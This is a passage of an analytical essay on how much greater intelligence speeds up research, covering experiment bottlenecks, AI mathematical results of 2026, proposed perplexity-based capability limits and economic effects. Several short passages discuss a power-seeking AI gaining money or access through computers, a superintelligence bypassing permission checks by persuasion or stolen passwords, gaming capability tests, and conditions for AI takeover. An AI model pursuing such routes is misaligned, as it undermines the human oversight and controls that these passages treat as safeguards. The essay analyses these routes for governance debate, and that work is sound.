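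This weakens Chollet's suggestion that people are close to the limit of learning efficiency. If a machine can finish with half as many actions, the typical person used at least twice as many as necessary. The comparison group was about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize hadn't selected for skill at puzzles, so the best human players may be much closer to the limit. Astra probably saved some actions by planning better after it understood a game, rather than by understanding it sooner. It had also read far more than any human player, although the designers tried to make games that need only basic knowledge of things like objects and counting.

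The games are also much simpler than most scientific problems. Their rules never change, each has a fixed goal, and a test takes one keystroke.

### Rediscovering relativity from old books

Repeating a great discovery would be a harder test of learning from limited evidence. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) proposes giving an AI system only the information available before a breakthrough such as relativity, then seeing whether it arrives at the same idea.

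Both success and failure would be hard to interpret. Old books often have modern introductions and footnotes, so a successful model's training data might have contained the answer. A failure might only show that the model had too little training text. In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich and elsewhere trained a model called Ranke-4B on text from before 1913. They used about 80 billion tokens, or pieces of words, while leading models train on more than ten trillion. If a model like Ranke-4B failed to discover general relativity, we would learn little about what a stronger one could do with the same evidence.

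In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts that language models would fail for a deeper reason: they have no mechanism for getting from a few puzzling observations to a new explanation. His main example is general relativity, because Einstein had so little data to compress into a theory. Zahavy accepts that the models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at formal proofs.

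Yudkowsky and Zahavy therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same case. If Einstein needed few observations, other physicists were held back mainly by the difficulty of thinking of the theory. A machine better at thinking of theories could get further with the same data, while one without that ability would gain little from more data. AI systems have since helped to prove famous conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis, so it is now hard to argue that they can't produce new ideas in mathematics. But a proof doesn't have to explain a strange observation, so Zahavy could still be right about physics. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release another test in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

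When the set of possible explanations is small, even a simple program can learn from little data. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that searches for the shortest formula that fits its data. It recovered known equations from physics, biology and business from a few noisy measurements. But people had already decided what to measure, which is much of the work in a real discovery. By contrast, the AI system titotal imagines starts with pixels and has no concept of mass, distance or wind.

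### A simulation of research with slow tests

Even a researcher who knows exactly which experiment to run has to wait for the result. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, simulated how much intelligence can help in that situation, to check claims that a superintelligence could develop decisive new technology within weeks.

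His simulated researcher has 100 ideas that might be useful and, in most versions, hundreds more that never are. Some ideas become testable only after others have worked. The researcher repeats four steps:

1. List every idea that it can test now.
2. With probability β, choose the idea that would help most. Otherwise, choose one at random.
3. Pay the cost of the test, whatever the result.
4. Keep the idea if it helps, and discard it if it doesn't.

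The number β, between 0 and 1, represents intelligence. If a share r of the available ideas are useful, the next test succeeds with probability β + (1 − β)r. Dividing this probability for a more intelligent researcher (βh) by the same probability for a less intelligent one (βl) gives the speedup:

M = [βh + (1 − βh)r] / [βl + (1 − βl)r]

If βh is 0.9 for a superintelligence, βl is 0.1 for an ordinary researcher, and one idea in ten is useful, then M is 0.91 / 0.19, or about 4.8. If half the ideas are useful instead, M is only about 1.7, because even random choices often succeed. As useful ideas become rarer, M rises towards a limit of 0.9 / 0.1, or 9.

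Luuk ran 100 simulations of each situation at each level of intelligence. A fast test took 1 unit of time and a slow one took 100. In some versions, ten important tests took much longer because they needed permission. The table gives the average time to finish.

| Situation | Ordinary (β = 0.1) | Superintelligent (β = 0.9) | Perfect (β = 1) | Speedup from ordinary to superintelligent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
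| Fast tests, most facts already known | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Fast tests | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Fast tests, some needing permission | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Slow tests | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Slow tests, some needing permission | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

Even the perfect chooser needed 902 units with slow tests, against 9.4 with fast ones. Both figures amount to about nine tests, so nearly all of the difference comes from the number of units Luuk assigned to each test. Intelligence was no less valuable with slow tests than with fast ones. If a unit is a day, the ordinary researcher took 24 years and the superintelligent one 2.7 years. That rules out a decisive invention within weeks, but a company or country that did 24 years of research in under three would still gain an enormous lead.

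The ceiling of 9 also rests on an assumption, that an ordinary researcher recognises the best idea one time in ten. If the true figure were one in a thousand, the ceiling would be 900. Nobody has measured this figure, so the simulation can't show how much faster than people a superintelligence could be. That depends on how much room there is above human ability, which Luuk already assumed in choosing β.

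Luuk concludes that permission requirements slow a superintelligence disproportionately. This is true in relative terms, since with fast tests they made the superintelligence almost five times slower and the ordinary researcher only 1.6 times slower. In absolute terms, they slowed the superintelligence less, adding 41 units compared with 56 for the ordinary researcher. The simulated superintelligence also can't persuade anyone to give permission, or steal the password of someone who has it. Luuk advises putting independent checks on dangerous actions, and the results support this only to the extent that a superintelligence can't bypass them.

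The most important simplification is that a test always takes the same amount of time. Luuk acknowledges this but replies that a new experimental method needs testing too. That is true, but the method can soon save more time than it took to develop. Suppose the perfect chooser spent two slow tests developing a method that cut later tests from 100 units of time to 10. It would finish in 200 + 9 × 10 = 290 units instead of 902. That is 30 times as fast as an ordinary researcher who never thought of the method, far above the supposed ceiling.

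Experimental methods sometimes become much cheaper. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and now costs less than $1,000. Lowering the cost took thousands of people and many years of engineering, so a superintelligence couldn't have done it just by thinking, but it might have gone through fewer failed designs.

Luuk also assumes that each test checks one idea. He thinks more informative tests would help only by a constant factor, but in the vial example, the benefit grows with the number of vials. Testing one vial at a time takes about 50 times as many tests as testing mixtures when there are 1,000 vials, and about 25,000 times as many when there are a million.

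Not every problem allows such clever tests. Luuk cites an estimate that there are about 10^33 possible drug-like molecules. The answers to 110 yes-or-no questions could in theory identify any one of them, but nobody can make half of those molecules for the first test, and if a mixture of drugs harms a patient, the cause may be how they interact.

### Fewer and faster experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to find ways around slow experiments. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from their book's online supplement, they suggest it could run many tests at once and untangle the confusing results afterwards. People avoid such experiments because the analysis is too hard, but for a very fast thinker, the analysis might take much less time than a second round of tests.

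They also suggest building faster equipment. An AI system might order a single bacterium with the genes to make many drugs, instead of ordering the drugs from a laboratory one at a time. It might also design a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so that the system could instruct it directly instead of waiting for human technicians.

Biologists already run many tests at once when they switch off thousands of genes in one dish of cells. The radio-controlled bacterium is much more speculative, because designing it would take slow experiments. Neither method removes the wait when the question is what happens over a long period. A company can't learn from a week of bacterial growth whether a drug is safe to take for ten years, unless it first finds an early sign that reliably predicts the later harm.

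If the experiments stay the same, even instant thinking can't make a project take less time than they do. When experiments take up half of a project's time and thinking takes up the rest, greater intelligence can at most double the speed. When experiments take up a tenth, it can make the project at most ten times as fast. Any further speedup has to come from running fewer experiments, running them at the same time, or shortening them.

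In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that people ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", and listed five things that can limit them. Cells, animals and machinery work at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have to wait for bigger accelerators. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. People impose constraints through laws, clinical trials and reluctance to change their habits. Physical laws cannot be broken.

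Amodei thought AI would gradually find ways around most of these limits, for example by replacing experiments on animals with faster ones on cells. He guessed that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. That is a tenfold speedup, while Yudkowsky had once imagined a fiftyfold speedup for science as a whole. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, and neither man derived his figure from data. Both accept that experiments would slow a superintelligence down, but they still expect decades of progress within a few years.

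The limits apply least to software and mathematics, where a test may take less than a second. With only about $100,000 of computing, one of Anthropic's models found a serious weakness in a proposed standard for digital signatures. An AI system that sought power might therefore focus first on goals it could reach through computers, then use the money or access it gained to run experiments.

### The Wright brothers and Los Alamos

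People with good judgement have sometimes beaten rivals with much more money. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, received $50,000 from the US War Department to build an aeroplane, and about $20,000 more from the Smithsonian. His machine fell into the Potomac River in October 1903 and again in December. Nine days after the second crash, Wilbur and Orville Wright flew at Kitty Hawk. They had spent about $1,000 from their bicycle business, roughly a seventieth of Langley's budget.

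Langley even had the better engine, with 52 horsepower against the Wrights' 12. But the brothers had realised that the main problem was controlling an aircraft in the air, and they practised with gliders before adding an engine. When their 1901 glider produced less lift than published tables predicted, they built a small wind tunnel from a wooden box and tested about 200 model wings in it over the next few months. They had invented a cheaper test, which Luuk's simulated researcher can't do. Langley used the whole aeroplane for each test, and each time the pilot nearly drowned.

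The Wrights chose a better approach than Langley, but this doesn't show that they were more intelligent. Langley was a distinguished astronomer and had already flown unmanned models more than a kilometre. The Wrights had also asked the Smithsonian for everything it could recommend on flight, so they started with knowledge that other people had spent a lot of money to gain. Many other inventors with little money built machines that never flew, and few people remember those inventors.

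Thinking can be a small part of a project's cost, as it was for the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project spent about $1.9 billion up to the end of 1945. Los Alamos, the laboratory where physicists designed the bombs, accounted for about $74 million of that, or 4%. More than four fifths went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the enriched uranium and plutonium. If a superintelligence had done all the work of Los Alamos for free, the project would have cost only 4% less, and anyone with the finished designs would still have needed enriched uranium or plutonium to build a bomb.

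However, better ideas could have made the plants cheaper. Much of Oak Ridge's uranium went through gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. Modern centrifuges do the same job with about a fiftieth of the electricity. Manhattan Project engineers worked on centrifuges but dropped them because they couldn't make them run reliably. Someone who knew how to build a good one could have saved far more than the whole budget of Los Alamos. Engineers learned how after the war, through years of work with real machines.

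The physicists at Los Alamos also managed without some experiments but not others. They trusted their calculations for the uranium bomb enough that they never tested a complete one before the attack on Hiroshima. The plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki had a more complicated design, and they insisted on a full test in New Mexico. They had originally planned a simpler plutonium bomb, but abandoned it in 1944 after measurements on the first plutonium from a reactor showed that the bomb would start to explode too early and fizzle. Some of them had suspected this, but they had to build a reactor and make the plutonium to find out how serious the problem was.

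## How far AI systems have passed the best humans in research

A mathematician, unlike the physicists at Los Alamos, can find a mistake just by rereading the argument, and a computer can now do the rereading. The mathematician writes the proof in Lean, a programming language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the basic assumptions of mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel in several languages because a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

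Mathematics and computer science are good places to look for room to improve on the best human reasoning, because results there can be checked quickly and reliably. In 2026, AI systems settled hundreds of questions that experts had worked on for years, so the experts weren't at the limit of what reasoning could achieve on those questions.

### Faster methods for hard problems

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Each puzzle has n switches and a list of rules such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 5 is off, or switch 8 is on". The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying all the settings takes 2^n steps, so each extra switch doubles the work. Over several decades, people found methods that take about 1.307^n steps, so each extra switch adds about 31% to the work. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed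 that no method can bring this growth below some fixed percentage above zero.

Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers relied on the hypothesis, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Most used it to argue that some other problem has no fast solution.

On 16 October 2026, a model at OpenAI and another at Anthropic each found a method that refutes it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives the running time of OpenAI's method on his blog (Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, and the posts below it) as roughly:

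Time ≈ e^(n / √(log n))

Here the percentage that each extra switch adds keeps shrinking as the puzzle grows, and eventually falls below any fixed figure. But it shrinks extremely slowly: the exponent per switch halves only when the puzzle grows from n switches to n⁴. If we ignore the constants that the formula leaves out, the new method overtakes the old one at about 1.1 million switches. By then, both need a number of steps with more than 100,000 digits.

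*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that much of the old theory can survive in a weaker form. It is still plausible that no method solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99, and most of the usual arguments work with that assumption instead. The AI systems disproved a supposed limit, but their method beats it only slightly.

People may have missed the refutation partly because so few were looking for one. Ryan Williams of MIT, a well-known sceptic of the hypothesis, told AFP that he felt vindicated (The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026)), but most of his colleagues had spent their time building on the hypothesis. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the limits of human reasoning than it would be if hundreds of people had tried to refute the hypothesis and failed.

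Earlier in October, an Anthropic model had supplied the main idea for faster solutions to two more familiar problems. 3SUM is the problem of determining whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The standard methods take about n² and n³ steps, respectively. For half a century, researchers had found only savings too small to lower those exponents, and many believed that nobody could lower them. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplified and strengthened the model's proof, and reached exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995.

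For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent saves about 1% of the steps in 3SUM, again ignoring constants. Saving half would require a list of about 10^376 numbers, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Programmers have no use for the improvement yet, but it matters to theorists because it proves that the old exponent wasn't the limit. It gives almost no indication of how far below 2 the true limit is.

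HAWK was a method for digital signatures, which prove that a message came from the holder of a secret key. It was a candidate to become a US standard that even quantum computers couldn't break, and it had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's key. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

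Cryptographers measure the strength of a key in bits. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the number of bits cuts the work by far more than half. An attacker with a million processors, each trying a billion possibilities per second, would need about ten million billion years to try all 2^128 possibilities for a key with 128 bits of strength, but only about five hours to try the 2^64 possibilities for a key with 64 bits.

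Unlike the believers in the Exponential Time Hypothesis, HAWK's reviewers were looking for this kind of flaw. But during the two years of review they also had other candidates to examine and other jobs to do, and nobody has published how many hours they spent on HAWK. With a few more months of work, experts might have found the attack too.

### The Riemann hypothesis

About 37.6 billion of the numbers below a trillion are prime, meaning they are divisible only by 1 and themselves. The standard formula for estimating this count is off by only about 38,000. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed a rule about where a function called the zeta function equals zero. If the rule holds, the formula's error in counting the primes below any number is never much larger than that number's square root. For 167 years nobody could prove the rule, and it became the most famous open problem in mathematics.

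On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, checked it within a day. They certified that it is correct in a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces in full. Dozens of people had run the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved exactly matches Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

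In a note quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge divides the credit between himself and Claude. He had the idea of combining two very different techniques that already worked together in a simpler setting, and he found the right place to try the same thing with the primes. He writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". At one point the argument needed a chain of steps, and Claude proposed one whose length grows with the square root of the numbers involved. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

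Few people could have given Claude that start. Alpöge finished top of his class at Harvard and won a prize for the best young researcher in mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Three months earlier, in August, another employee had told an unreleased version of Claude to make a real attempt at the problem. It failed, but it improved a bound on how many of the function's zeros obey Riemann's rule, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). By November, Claude had an expert guide and could build on OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, though nobody can say how much each of these contributed.

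Experts had not expected a proof so soon. A week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus still expected one around 2035. In October, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had suggested 2050. Both estimates were partly guesses about how far the problem lay beyond existing methods, which people seem to be bad at judging.

They may also have been closer to a proof than those dates suggest. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing one for months without AI, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that others are still working through his draft of about 900 pages. He says it has gaps and is far from ready. If he manages to repair it, that will show that humans could have found a proof without AI, and that the AI system only found one sooner.

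### How many attempts it took

We can learn little from a list of famous successes without knowing the number of failures. OpenAI gave one of its models about 4,000 open problems, in most cases with a single prompt. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, or about 9%. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Aaronson reports that the model used roughly three hours of heavy computing per problem. A mathematician working 2,000 hours a year would need about six years to spend three hours on each.

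There is no human success rate to compare with the 9%, because no group of mathematicians has spent three hours on each of 4,000 open problems. The human rate would surely be close to zero, since specialists had worked on many of these problems for years. The 9% rate also doesn't measure how hard the remaining problems are. Some may need only a second attempt or a slightly better model. P versus NP is not among the solved problems, though Aaronson is sure it was attempted.

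Some successes have required far more than three hours. According to Scientific American, OpenAI announced in September that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning that in rare cases they make a fluid's speed infinite, which can't happen in nature. Aaronson says the result took a system of 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing. An answer produced this way is stronger evidence of what an organisation of AI systems can do than of how well any one system thinks.

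"Solutions or progress" also covers results of very different value. Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that it is the theorem people wanted. In late October, OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. OpenAI described this as part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the problem specifically excludes the weak kind of existence that OpenAI proved, unless it comes with further properties. The theorem is correct, but if Woit is right, it doesn't settle the part of the problem that OpenAI said it did. This dispute couldn't arise over the Riemann hypothesis, because its formal statement was already in Mathlib.

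A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, so we can measure what share of it an AI system solves. FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. In July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of its hardest level, Tier 4. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem in it that no AI system had solved before.

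In physics, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave Astra 50 unpublished calculations for their benchmark *TheoPhysEval*. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Astra got the right final answer to 49 of them, for under $3 each on average. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the researchers found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

Those mistakes point to a limit on what such tests can measure. The people who write a question usually have to know the answer, so a perfect score shows only that a system can do what at least one expert has already done. A system that understands a question better than the person who wrote the answer key can lose marks for a correct answer. Benchmarks can therefore show AI systems catching up with experts, but measuring how far they have passed them requires open problems.

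### Better ideas or more work

The 2026 results prove that human output in mathematics was below the ceiling, but not that the best human thinking was. An AI system can beat a mathematician in several ways without having a better idea than a mathematician could have.

One way AI systems can surpass the best human researchers is by knowing more. When researchers analyzed OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, they found many familiar ideas. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that people had toyed with these ideas but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. A model is trained on text about every branch of mathematics, while a person can spend years mastering one branch and so may never meet a technique from another that would have helped.

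AI systems can also do some research work much faster than the best humans. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in a 129-page paper in 1995, and mathematicians expected translating the proof into Lean to take several years. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that an Anthropic model did it in 11 days, proving about 30,300 smaller theorems on the way, or almost two a minute. People already knew how to do this work, and it required no discovery on the scale of Wiles's, but the model did it perhaps a hundred times faster than they would have.

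AI systems also benefit from making many attempts at a problem. If a model has a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Lean makes this strategy practical because it rejects failed proofs automatically. Without such a check, as when judging whether a research project is worth starting, someone is left with a hundred answers and no way of knowing which to keep. Part of the machines' lead in mathematics might therefore disappear in other fields. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

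Some of the evidence does suggest that the systems had better ideas. OpenAI's model usually had one prompt and three hours per problem, so repeated attempts can't explain most of its 372 results unless it made a great many within those hours. Keating's first impression was that the Riemann proof uses completely different ideas from the quasi-Riemann proof. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked since about 2009 on the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that certain puzzles are too hard to solve even very roughly. She found that OpenAI's proof rests on a new and bizarre construction that she would not have chosen. But two rival companies' models found almost the same refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on the same day, so that refutation looks more like a result that had come within reach of any system at about that level than a product of exceptional insight.

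Researchers could do more to distinguish between these explanations. They could give a model the literature of only one field, limit it to the number of steps a person could think through in a year, or record how often it succeeds on a single attempt. Companies have had little reason to run such experiments, because customers and rivals don't care which advantage produced a proof. The answer matters more for predicting future progress, since more computing power is sure to allow more attempts, but nobody knows how quickly it will lead to better ideas.

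### Whether people can follow the results

Some AI proofs at first seemed impossible for people to understand, as we might expect if AI systems had moved far beyond human ability, but people have since come to understand at least one of them. On the night OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, Moshkovitz told her husband, Aaronson, that it read like the work of someone on psychedelics, and called its central construction "alien craziness". Three weeks later, after studying it with several colleagues and GPT-6 Astra, she gave two talks explaining how it works. She describes the main innovation as "Hadamard with a noise test".

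The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis became easier to follow even sooner, because researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). In both this case and Moshkovitz's, the argument was hard to follow largely because of how the model had written it. Once someone had explained the idea, specialists could use it and improve on it. This fits the argument that people can in principle understand anything, given time, but it also shows that understanding a discovery is much easier than making one, since these specialists hadn't found the proofs themselves in years of trying.

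The Riemann proof is a harder case. Alpöge tried to produce an English version but gave up after more than 250,000 pages. At 20 pages a day, reading those pages would take 34 years. Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, complained that mathematics is about why something is true, which the proof doesn't explain at all (The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Alpöge admits that he published before he had mastered the mathematics around his argument (Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)).

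However, length in Lean is a poor measure of how hard an idea is. The Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, although Wiles's paper has only 129 pages and many specialists understand it. The code is long because it must spell out everything the paper takes for granted. The Riemann proof has 17 million lines, only about a third more. Its essential argument may also fit into a few hundred pages, and Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify it massively.

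Impagliazzo is less hopeful about what will be left for people to do. He told AFP that until now, the same researchers have both solved problems and explained the solutions. He thinks AI will take over most of the solving, and people will verify and explain the solutions until AI gets better at that too. In October, people were already using Astra to help them understand Astra-like proofs. If they come to rely on it completely, the fact that they can follow an explanation will be weak evidence that their own ability is close to the machine's.

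### Measuring the distance above humans

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. As The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Such an agreement needs a number that everyone can measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

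Perplexity = 2^(average of log₂(1/p))

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word before seeing it. (Models predict tokens, not whole words.) If a model gives every correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Perplexity has a floor. Nobody can know whether a novelist will call the heroine Anna or Emma, so even a perfect predictor would sometimes be surprised. The average surprise in the formula is the sum of two parts:

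Average surprise = unpredictability of the text + the model's own error

Nobody knows how large the irreducible part is, so if a model has a perplexity of 8, the best possible score could be 7.9 or 4.

Near the floor, a large gain in ability can also look tiny. In a physics article of 1,000 words, only one word, the final answer, might depend on a difficult calculation. A model that can't do the calculation might give the right answer a probability of one in 1,000, which is a loss of about 10 bits on that word. A model that can do it has almost no loss there. If both models predict the other words equally well, the difference averages out to a hundredth of a bit per word, and perplexity falls from 8 to about 7.94.

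The measure is also a strange way to compare AI systems with people. Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) that people are worse at predicting the next token than even quite small models of the time, which couldn't do any research. On this measure, machines passed humans years before they proved any important theorem, so a limit would have to be based on experience of what models at each level can do, not on how far they are above people.

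Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable. Companies first train a model to predict text, which lowers its perplexity. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. This can make the model far better at proving theorems without making it any better at predicting the next word. Kaplan warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies to do more reinforcement learning.

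He also thinks the measure is easy to game. A company could, for example, lower a model's score without reducing its ability by adding a step that makes its predictions less confident during the test, then removing it afterwards. An inspector with access to the model could catch that trick, but it would be much harder to correct for reinforcement learning, or for the extra ability a model gains from more time to think or from working with thousands of copies of itself.

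Another proposed test, *SuperARC*, tries to measure intelligence without relying on human text or answer keys. Hector Zenil and colleagues presented it in 2025 and based it on algorithmic randomness. A sequence is algorithmically random if no program much shorter than the sequence can produce it. Ordinary compression software can't detect a pattern in the digits of pi, but a short program can generate any number of them. The test gives an AI system a sequence and asks it to predict how the sequence continues or to write a program that produces it. A short program that captures the rule scores much higher than one that merely prints the sequence. People can generate an endless supply of new sequences, so a model can't have memorised the answers.

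The language models that Zenil and colleagues tested did badly, and newer versions weren't reliably better than older ones. They concluded that the models relied mainly on memory. Their own program, which combines a search for short explanations with more conventional methods, did better on short sequences of ones and zeros. This is less impressive because the program uses the same theory as the scoring, and exhaustive search works best on short sequences. The models also predate the results of 2026. A system that has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis clearly relies on more than memory, whatever it would score on such sequences.

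A test of this kind could in principle measure ability far above the human level, because no person has to know the best answer. But no general method can find the shortest program for a long sequence, for the same reason that no computer can run AIXI, so Zenil and colleagues have to estimate its length. The test can show that one system found a shorter program than another, but not how much shorter the best possible program would be.

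## What AI ability has achieved in work, security, forecasting and persuasion

AI systems began solving famous mathematical problems before they had replaced many truck drivers, as the economist Noah Smith pointed out in 2026 on his blog, Noahpinion. A model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem, while employment in long-distance trucking was slightly higher than a decade earlier. Most people used AI every day, but they still drove to work, sat in front of a computer and collected a salary.

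Smith quotes two other writers who noticed the same thing. Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about biotechnology, met someone at a conference who would have expected today's AI to have changed the world far more than it has. The investor Clifford Sosin suggests talking to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for an hour, then to your ten smartest friends, and asking yourself which is smarter. He thinks superintelligence has arrived and turned out to be "kind of incremental".

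People have offered four main explanations, which predict different things:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Low returns to intelligence | Better models achieve little more, even where they can act freely and quickly see the results |
| Bottlenecks | Large gains where no slow step or permission stands in the way, and small gains elsewhere |
| Uneven ability | Machines take over work made up entirely of tasks they do well, but one weak task keeps a person in the job |
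| Too little time | Gains keep coming for decades as firms reorganise, even if the models stop improving |

Sosin argues that the returns to intelligence are low because it only fills the gaps between facts people already have. It does this very well in coding, mathematics and most administrative work. But he argues that most of what matters depends on complex systems, and a better reasoner doesn't produce new facts about them. This is partly an argument about bottlenecks, because it implies that the same reasoner would achieve more with better instruments and more experiments.

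Teslo blames bottlenecks, especially in how governments and institutions work. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* makes a similar case. Builders have known how to put up houses for centuries, but London has a housing crisis because planning rules and local opposition stop them. A better drug design likewise doesn't help if nobody can get it through the institutions that have to test and approve it.

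Arvind Narayanan thinks too little time has passed. In a July 2026 lecture, published by AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he compares AI to electricity. Factory owners first tried replacing the central steam engine with electric power and leaving everything else as it was, which didn't work. It took 40 years to develop an approach that worked, sending power wherever a machine needed it and rearranging the factory around the assembly line. Narayanan expects this kind of reorganisation to take decades with AI too, and says it hasn't really started even in software.

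The comparison may exaggerate the delay, since a firm can switch to a better model without rebuilding anything. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly. But as a reader of Noahpinion pointed out, good models had existed for only about a year when Smith wrote, and even a firm that adopts them immediately has to work out what to do differently.

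Smith adds in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, from November, that new technologies rarely raise output smoothly. A technology does little until it is worth adopting, then raises productivity in one place in a short, rapid burst. If AI works like this, the first bursts could be dramatic for the people involved but not show up in a national average.

### Gains from copying

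Smith takes seriously Chollet's idea that human intelligence may be close to its limit, but he expects large gains from AI either way. The number of human workers depends on birth rates, which are falling. The owner of an AI system can add workers by building another data centre, and can pay for it with the last one's earnings. Smith compares this to discovering how to manufacture more land in any city. Robots could extend the advantage to physical work, and a data centre the size of a football field could control a robot the size of an ant.

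Machines might also pick up knowledge that people can't write down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chip-making machines that are so smooth that, if one were as big as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith says nobody knows exactly how Zeiss does it, because the skill consists of many small tricks spread among many employees. An AI system could follow every worker and sensor in a factory at once, suggest hundreds of small changes and keep the ones that helped. It would need to process a lot of data quickly, but it wouldn't need exceptional intelligence.

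One reader doubted both points, arguing that recording what workers do doesn't reveal why they do it. The reader added that people don't build endless amounts of any other equipment, because each extra machine adds less and old ones wear out. Smith replied that AI would still leave each person with far more machines working for them, just as people today have far more than a farmer with a few tools and animals.

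These are arguments about wealth, and the owners of the machines could keep both the wealth and the control. On control, Smith bets in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* that AI could already take over the Earth if it had permanent autonomy and long-term memory, highly capable robots, and a fully automated supply chain for making more AI, though he says he might be wrong. Apart from memory, these are all resources or freedom to act. If Smith is right, AI systems already have most of the intelligence they would need, and people are safe mainly because they control those resources and how freely AI can act.

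### Paid work and the wider economy

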